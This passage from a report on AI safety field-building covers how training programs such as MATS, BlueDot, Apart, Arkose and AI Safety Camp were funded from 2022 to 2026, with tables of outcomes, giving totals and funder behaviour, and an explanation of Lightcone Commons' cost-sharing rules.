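Funding may have mattered indirectly, because grants to one program helped build the community that attracted another. Pivotal held its fellowship in London offices that also housed BlueDot Impact, Apollo Research and MATS's extension program. Open Philanthropy had paid for a London extension of MATS, and Apollo's founders had met through MATS's network.

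Pivotal was still running in late 2026. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* uses the public project lists of Pivotal, MATS, SPAR and AI Safety Camp.

### University groups move to Kairos

Student AI safety groups also got a new funder. Open Philanthropy, later renamed Coefficient Giving, closed its funding program for university groups and handed most of the AI safety groups over to Kairos, which already supported their organizers. Open Philanthropy had earlier passed its funding of effective altruism groups to CEA, and had been waiting for a suitable organization to take on the AI safety groups.

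Open Philanthropy wanted to move its small grants programs elsewhere when it could. It thought student organizers needed more active support than it had given them, and that Kairos was better placed to provide that support. It said its view of the groups' value had not changed.

Kairos took over before the old program ended, whereas Good Ventures' exits left grantees to look for a new donor themselves. Kairos could also advise the groups it funded, while Open Philanthropy had often lacked the staff to deal with small applicants. The announcement gave no sums, so it is unclear whether the groups received more or less money after the change. An organizer whom Kairos rejects may find it harder to get a second opinion, since the field's largest funder no longer has its own program for student groups.

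### Fellowships at AI companies

AI companies have started to pay for training directly. Anthropic announced a pilot in which 10 to 15 fellows would work full-time with its researchers for six months, beginning in March 2025. Anthropic would provide funding and mentors but would not employ the fellows. It wanted each fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. It did not publish a budget. Anthropic was still planning new cohorts in July 2026.

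Anthropic mainly wanted people in the middle of technical careers, a group Arkose was also trying to reach. Anthropic could offer them half a year of paid work, compared with a call and an introduction from Arkose. It also had some evidence that this worked, because it had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year.

Companies support independent programs too, mostly with their employees' time. At the start of MATS's summer 2026 program, Anthropic was to run a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere would pitch projects to fellows. This also helps the companies recruit, and fellows from this part of MATS often go on to work at one of those organizations. Gifts of computing and software have been small by comparison. MATS values them at $35,000 from Anthropic in 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $120,000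 from OpenAI in 2026.

A new fellowship can compete with older programs for mentors. This had already happened in the winter of 2023–24, when Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, ran two research programs at the same time as MATS. Some MATS mentors said they would otherwise have mentored elsewhere. Company fellowships have an advantage in recruiting mentors because the company already employs them.

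### Outcomes from 2022 to 2026

Open Philanthropy was a major funder of MATS, which grew, but its support did not guarantee growth. It was also a major funder of the Atlas Fellowship, which closed, and of SPARC and Non-Trivial, which had to replace its funding.

| Program | Participants | Main funders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 31 in summer 2022; 98 in summer 2025; 120 planned for summer 2026 | Open Philanthropy | Grew |
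| Anthropic Fellows | 10 to 15 planned for the first cohort | Anthropic | Started in 2025 and continued |
| WhiteBox Research | 13 in the first cohort | LTFF | Started in 2023 and ran a second cohort |
| Apart Research | More than 3,500 in hackathons by spring 2025; more than 8,700 by late 2026 | Open Philanthropy, LTFF and SFF; many donors to its 2025 appeal | Hackathons grew; staff and longer training shrank |
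| AI Safety Camp | 130 in 2024, besides project leads | Private donors, then SFF | Continued, but cut most stipends |
| ERA | – | Open Philanthropy | Changed: narrowed to AI |
| Pivotal (formerly CHERI) | – | Open Philanthropy | Changed: moved its fellowship to London |
| University AI safety groups | – | Open Philanthropy, then Kairos | Changed funder |
| SPARC | – | Open Philanthropy, then "quant sponsors" | Changed funder |
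| Non-Trivial | – | Open Philanthropy, with an exit grant in 2025 | Changed: combined legally with Leaf |
| AI Safety Support's own program | – | FTX Future Fund in 2022 | Closed in 2023 |
| Atlas Fellowship | 111 in 2022 | Open Philanthropy and FTX Future Fund | Closed in 2023 |
| Arkose | 311 professionals from December 2023 to June 2025 | SFF | Closed in 2025 |

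## Was money short, or were funders unwilling to pay for entry programs?

Giving to AI safety grew several-fold between 2023 and 2025, so a general shortage of money can't explain why Apart and Arkose ran out in mid-2025. It better explains the shortfalls of 2023. By 2025 the larger problem was that few funders would pay a training program's general running costs, and the biggest of them concentrated its support on a few programs it favored.

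There are four plausible explanations for the programs' trouble, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Less money overall | Total giving falls, and research groups suffer along with courses and camps |
| Too few staff to assess applications | Slow answers, little feedback and a preference for large grants, even at funders with money to spare |
| Money reserved for research or experienced people | Research groups raise money while entry programs struggle, even in good years |
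| Sound rejection of weaker programs | Evaluators who judge separately turn down the same programs |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Lack of money is especially hard to separate from lack of merit, because even a fund that ranks every applicant correctly will reject good ones when it runs low on money.

### How much money was there?

The yearly figures come from different counts, so they show the direction of change better than its size.

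| Year | Giving to AI safety | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $665 million in cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute; about $20 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Leaves out most regular grants |
| 2022 | About $60 million from the FTX Future Fund, SFF and the LTFF | Leaves out Open Philanthropy; includes some grants outside AI |
| 2023 | About $80 million from Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF | Leaves out smaller donors and companies |
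| 2024 | About $46 million from SFF and the LTFF, and perhaps $30 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | Leaves out Open Philanthropy; includes some grants outside AI |
| 2025 | About $566 million from eight funders | Counts some money twice; includes some grants outside AI |

The large sum for 2021 is misleading because the Future of Life Institute received it as one gift that it could spend over many years. The 2022 figure includes about $32 million from the FTX Future Fund, and it stops at August because grantees might have had to return later payments.

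The 2025 total is the sum of the estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Open Philanthropy accounts for $409 million of it, based on the public grant lists of two of its funds. Open Philanthropy's own figure for technical AI safety, security and field-building is $351 million, which is still more than seven times the $46 million in Open Philanthropy grants that make up most of the 2023 figure. The 2023 count was probably narrower, and multi-year grants are counted in full in the year they are awarded. But even if Open Philanthropy gave three times as much in 2023 as the count suggests, its giving more than doubled in two years.

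Public grant lists also leave out a lot of funding. Open Philanthropy says its database generally omits grants it advises for donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024, across all causes. Manifund has since built a larger database, Trace, which covers $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003, according to *Announcing Trace*. It includes rough guesses for funders that don't report their grants. Manifund warns that AI did most of the sorting by subject and may have made mistakes, so Trace isn't a reliable way to separate training funding from research funding.

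The best evidence that funding actually fell is for 2023. Skoglund and Jona cite an estimate by Stephen McAleese that the major funders would give AI safety about 30% less that year than in 2022. They doubted the exact figure, because it seemed to undercount Open Philanthropy's funding, but thought a fall was likely. More people were also asking for money. The field had grown from roughly 20 full-time technical researchers at the end of 2016 to about 300 in September 2022. In 2023 Lightspeed Grants received about 600 applications and the Nonlinear Network about 500. Both were new that year, as was Manifund's regranting, but four of the five new grantmakers had less than $10 million to give between them.

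For years, the alignment researcher John Wentworth had mostly heard from grantmakers that they lacked good projects. In July 2023, he wrote that within a month or two the problem had become a lack of money.

### The share that went to training

None of these counts gives a yearly total for training. Grants to MATS are a partial substitute because they are unusually well documented. Open Philanthropy's known awards to MATS were about $4.6 million in 2022, $5.3 million in 2023, $7.1 million in 2024 and $26.0 million in 2025. In 2025, Open Philanthropy also gave $25.6 million for three years of general support to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory AI safety courses.

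The two programs therefore received nearly $52 million in new awards in one year, about 15% of the $351 million that Open Philanthropy committed. The two large general grants are together worth about $20 million a year when spread over the years they cover. Other training programs also got money, so the totals for all training programs were higher.

Funders were still paying for people to enter the field in 2025. BlueDot received funding that year, and its courses are open to people with much less experience than a typical MATS fellow. But most training programs were not getting the money that was available. The $200,000 that Arkose could not find was about 0.4% of what MATS and BlueDot together received in 2025.

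### Too few people to give it away

In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote that all three of its AI teams, including the field-building team that dealt with training programs, were quite understaffed. The wider group working on global catastrophic risks was hiring for 16 positions at the time. Skoglund and Jona concluded that the AI teams were limited more by their capacity to assess grants than by a lack of funds.

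By contrast, the LTFF's managers wanted to fund more applicants than the fund could afford. So in 2023, applicants faced a field that was short of money even though its largest funder had money to spare.

The staff shortage eased in 2024. Open Philanthropy grew from just over 100 people to nearly 150, and its field-building team opened two public calls for proposals, one for work that prepares people and organizations to deal with the risks of advanced AI and one for programs and events. MATS and BlueDot found 2025 easier, but Apart got only small grants from Open Philanthropy, and Arkose heard little from anyone. This suggests that the staff shortage wasn't the only obstacle.

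Large grants still had an advantage. Manifund counted 232 grants from Open Philanthropy in 2025, which averaged nearly $1.8 million, far more than a small course would need.

A funder can make small grants cheaply and without a large staff if it accepts more mistakes. BlueDot, for example, began making grants on a large scale in 2026 and by November had made 1,276, worth $9.15 million in total, or about $7,200 each. Its smaller grants need a 15-minute application and take five days on average. Few of these grants would keep a training program open.

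By then the LTFF was probably limited more by its managers' time than by money. It had given $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, but its public database lists only 20 grants totaling $1.2 million for 2025. When it announced its closure in August 2026, it still had enough money for about three more years at that rate. A shortage of money may well explain Apart's rejection, but grants probably declined later in part because the managers had other things to do.

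### Was research easier to fund?

Apart had found that restricted grants, which pay only for a particular research project, were much easier to get than general support. Its leader named OpenAI's nonprofit, the Foresight Institute, Schmidt Sciences and some companies as sources of project money.

Many funders restricted their money in this way. The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners put together £27 million for alignment research. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies helped set up, gave more than $5 million to 11 research projects, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Schmidt Sciences supported 27 projects with $10 million. In 2024, Open Philanthropy's technical team spent roughly $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do. A camp or a course could not have used any of this money for its usual work.

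The available money was still hard to win. UK AISI reports that the Alignment Project's first round drew more than 800 applicants, and it announced 60 grantees, or about 7%. An organization that mainly gives career advice could not compete for such grants, but Apart could because it had research managers and published papers.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, is the strongest example in support of Apart's position. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. The main supporters were Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. At least two of these mainly funded research projects and would have been unlikely to back a standalone course.

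But FAR.AI planned to spend the money on more than research projects. It wanted to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a technical governance group, offer fellowships and internships to over 20 people a year, and hold three Alignment Workshops a year instead of two. So some funders who backed a research organization were also paying for training, inside an institution they already trusted. FAR.AI didn't publish how much each funder gave or on what conditions, so training may have been a small part of the total.

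The $30 million therefore supports a weaker version of Apart's claim. An organization known mainly for research could approach more funders, and could add a fellowship once it had their support. An organization known mainly for training had to persuade one of a few funders to cover its salaries. MATS and BlueDot succeeded and received very generous general support, but in both cases it came mainly from Open Philanthropy.

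There is less evidence that funders reserved their money for experienced people. Arkose closed even though it worked with professors and research engineers, and BlueDot grew while teaching beginners. Funders did favor programs that could show their graduates had succeeded. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy praised MATS, the Astra Fellowship, LASR Labs and ERA for producing some of the top technical talent in AI safety, and mentioned a MATS graduate whose work won a best-paper award at a leading conference. It is harder to show that a hackathon or a 37-minute call led to someone's later paper.

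### Why did applicants hear so little?

Funders have said more about their priorities than about individual rejections. When EA Funds launched its new AI fund in 2026, it wrote that the field has "a lot of machinery for finding and developing people" and much less for starting new organizations. A funder who believes this may rate a decent new course below a decent new research group.

*ACX Grants*, a program outside AI safety run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, was unusually open about its refusals. It funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025, and *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says many of the other 612 applicants had great ideas. The program turned some down because evaluators could not look deeply enough to feel comfortable, because of conflicts of interest, or because it had too little money. It turned down others because their ideas, though good, didn't suit its approach.

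Refusals in AI safety probably had a similar mixture of causes. Every major funder that Arkose approached turned it down, which is some evidence that they had doubts about the program. This evidence is weaker than several independent judgments would be, because the funders may have shared a worry about putting off senior researchers or heard one another's opinions. Most of SFF's evaluators also recommended no money for AI Safety Camp in 2025. It is less clear that funders doubted Apart, which was told that its LTFF application had scored very well.

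SFF asks its evaluators to give some positive or negative feedback to the organizations they assess. In September 2026, the head of the company that runs its process admitted that the year's round had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications had gone unfunded even though evaluators recommended them. Those applications were not turned down because of the quality of the applicants' work or a lack of money.

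Many large funders prefer to find projects themselves. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation that expects to give up to $100 million in 2026, doesn't respond to most proposals. Astralis, another foundation planning to give about that much, takes no unsolicited requests. In Manifund's table, the funders that accept general applications expect to give about $142 million in total in 2026, less than 8% of the overall sum. Coefficient Giving is not among them, but it has an open call for training and mentorship programs and promises decisions within three months. A new course can therefore apply to the largest funder in the field, but has far fewer options if it is rejected.

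### What happened when the money grew

Manifund's estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 total. The 2026 total exaggerates the increase because it includes Coefficient Giving's $1 billion budget for all catastrophic risks and counts some money under more than one funder. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for another $250 million. AI safety groups had no way to apply to the foundation, and by November it had not published a list of its grants for making society more resilient to AI.

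Much more money may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the possible flow at $40 billion a year and tied it to two stock market listings, presumably Anthropic's and OpenAI's. EA Funds quotes a range of $37 billion to $100 billion a year for what AI wealth could add to giving across all causes. Anthropic went public in November 2026, but employees usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell their shares, so little of that money has gone into 2026 grants.

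It would also bring back the risk of several funders losing money at once, much as they did in 2022 when FTX failed and Meta's shares fell. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One commenter had got an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and would have guessed higher if anything. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of their wealth in AI too, so a crash could also hit them. Another commenter thought this might matter less than it seems, because safety funding could be worth much less if AI had stalled.

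Of the new funds, the Transformative AI Fund is the closest replacement for the LTFF. It typically gives less than $150,000 and expects grants above $300,000 to be rare. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* lists training for researchers and practitioners among the things the fund supports. But by November 1 the fund had not published any grants, and it warned of slow responses on its application form. The German investor Jan Beckers has also committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund that supports new organizations and people at any career stage.

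### How Lightcone Commons divides money

Lightcone Commons is the largest new funding source open to anyone. Under the rules in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), each evaluator ranks projects and decides how much each project should get before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Funders can also rank projects, or rank the evaluators whose judgment they want to follow. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets, up to the smaller of the amounts they want to give. Whoever wants to give more pays the rest.

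Suppose Ada has $300,000 to allocate and Ben has $100,000. Ada wants a camp to get $80,000, and Ben wants it to get $120,000.

| Part of the camp's grant | Ada pays | Ben pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $80,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Next $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| **Total** | **$60,000** | **$60,000** |

Ben could not have paid the $120,000 alone. Because Ada shares the cost, the camp gets the full amount he wanted and he has $40,000 left for the next project on his list.

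No evaluator can block a grant that another wants to make, which helps programs that evaluators disagree about. The evaluators include both Mowshowitz, who has recommended AI Safety Camp to donors, and Habryka, who advised the LTFF against funding it. The camp would need support from only one of them, as long as that person's money didn't run out on programs they ranked higher.

The platform also removes some of the delays that hurt programs in 2023 and 2025. One application reaches every funder and evaluator in the round, and it doesn't first need a speculation grant, whereas SFF applications generally did. Some people have budgets to pay a project immediately and get their money back if the next round funds it. One reader complained that applicants might wait two to five months. Habryka expected the wait to average about two months at first, and two to three weeks once rounds were monthly.

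Small programs may still be at a disadvantage. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that goes through them, so ten grants of $50,000 earn them the same as one grant of $500,000 but take longer to assess.

Habryka had planned a first round of $15 million to $25 million, but by November 1 the platform expected the round to distribute about $45 million. Readers can check for grants to courses and camps in the report on the round, which Lightcone Commons had published by mid-November. One recipient outside the training field, the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, announced a grant of $275,000.

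### Did entry programs get a share?

The larger and better-known programs did get funding. BlueDot had raised $71 million in total by September 2026 and planned to grow from 20 staff to around 50. Coefficient Giving also transferred a program that funds career changes to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it. MATS added a third cohort, and AI Safety Camp got a larger grant from SFF than in 2025.

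The camp's basic approach had hardly changed, so its recovery is hard to explain if the earlier refusals were only about quality. The simplest explanation is that it had been close to the funding bar and SFF could now afford to lower that bar. Even so, SFF's extra money mostly made grants larger. The amount it recommended rose by 84% between 2025 and its main 2026 round, but the number of grants rose by only 31%.

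Smaller projects were still competing for very little money. In the summer of 2026, a new scheme called grantmaking.ai gave away $1 million in grants averaging about $30,000. It received 581 applications and reviewers endorsed 91, but it had money for only 33. At least 58 endorsed projects, not all of them related to training, therefore got nothing from that round. Lightcone Commons has since imported applications from the scheme, so some of these projects may have found money there.
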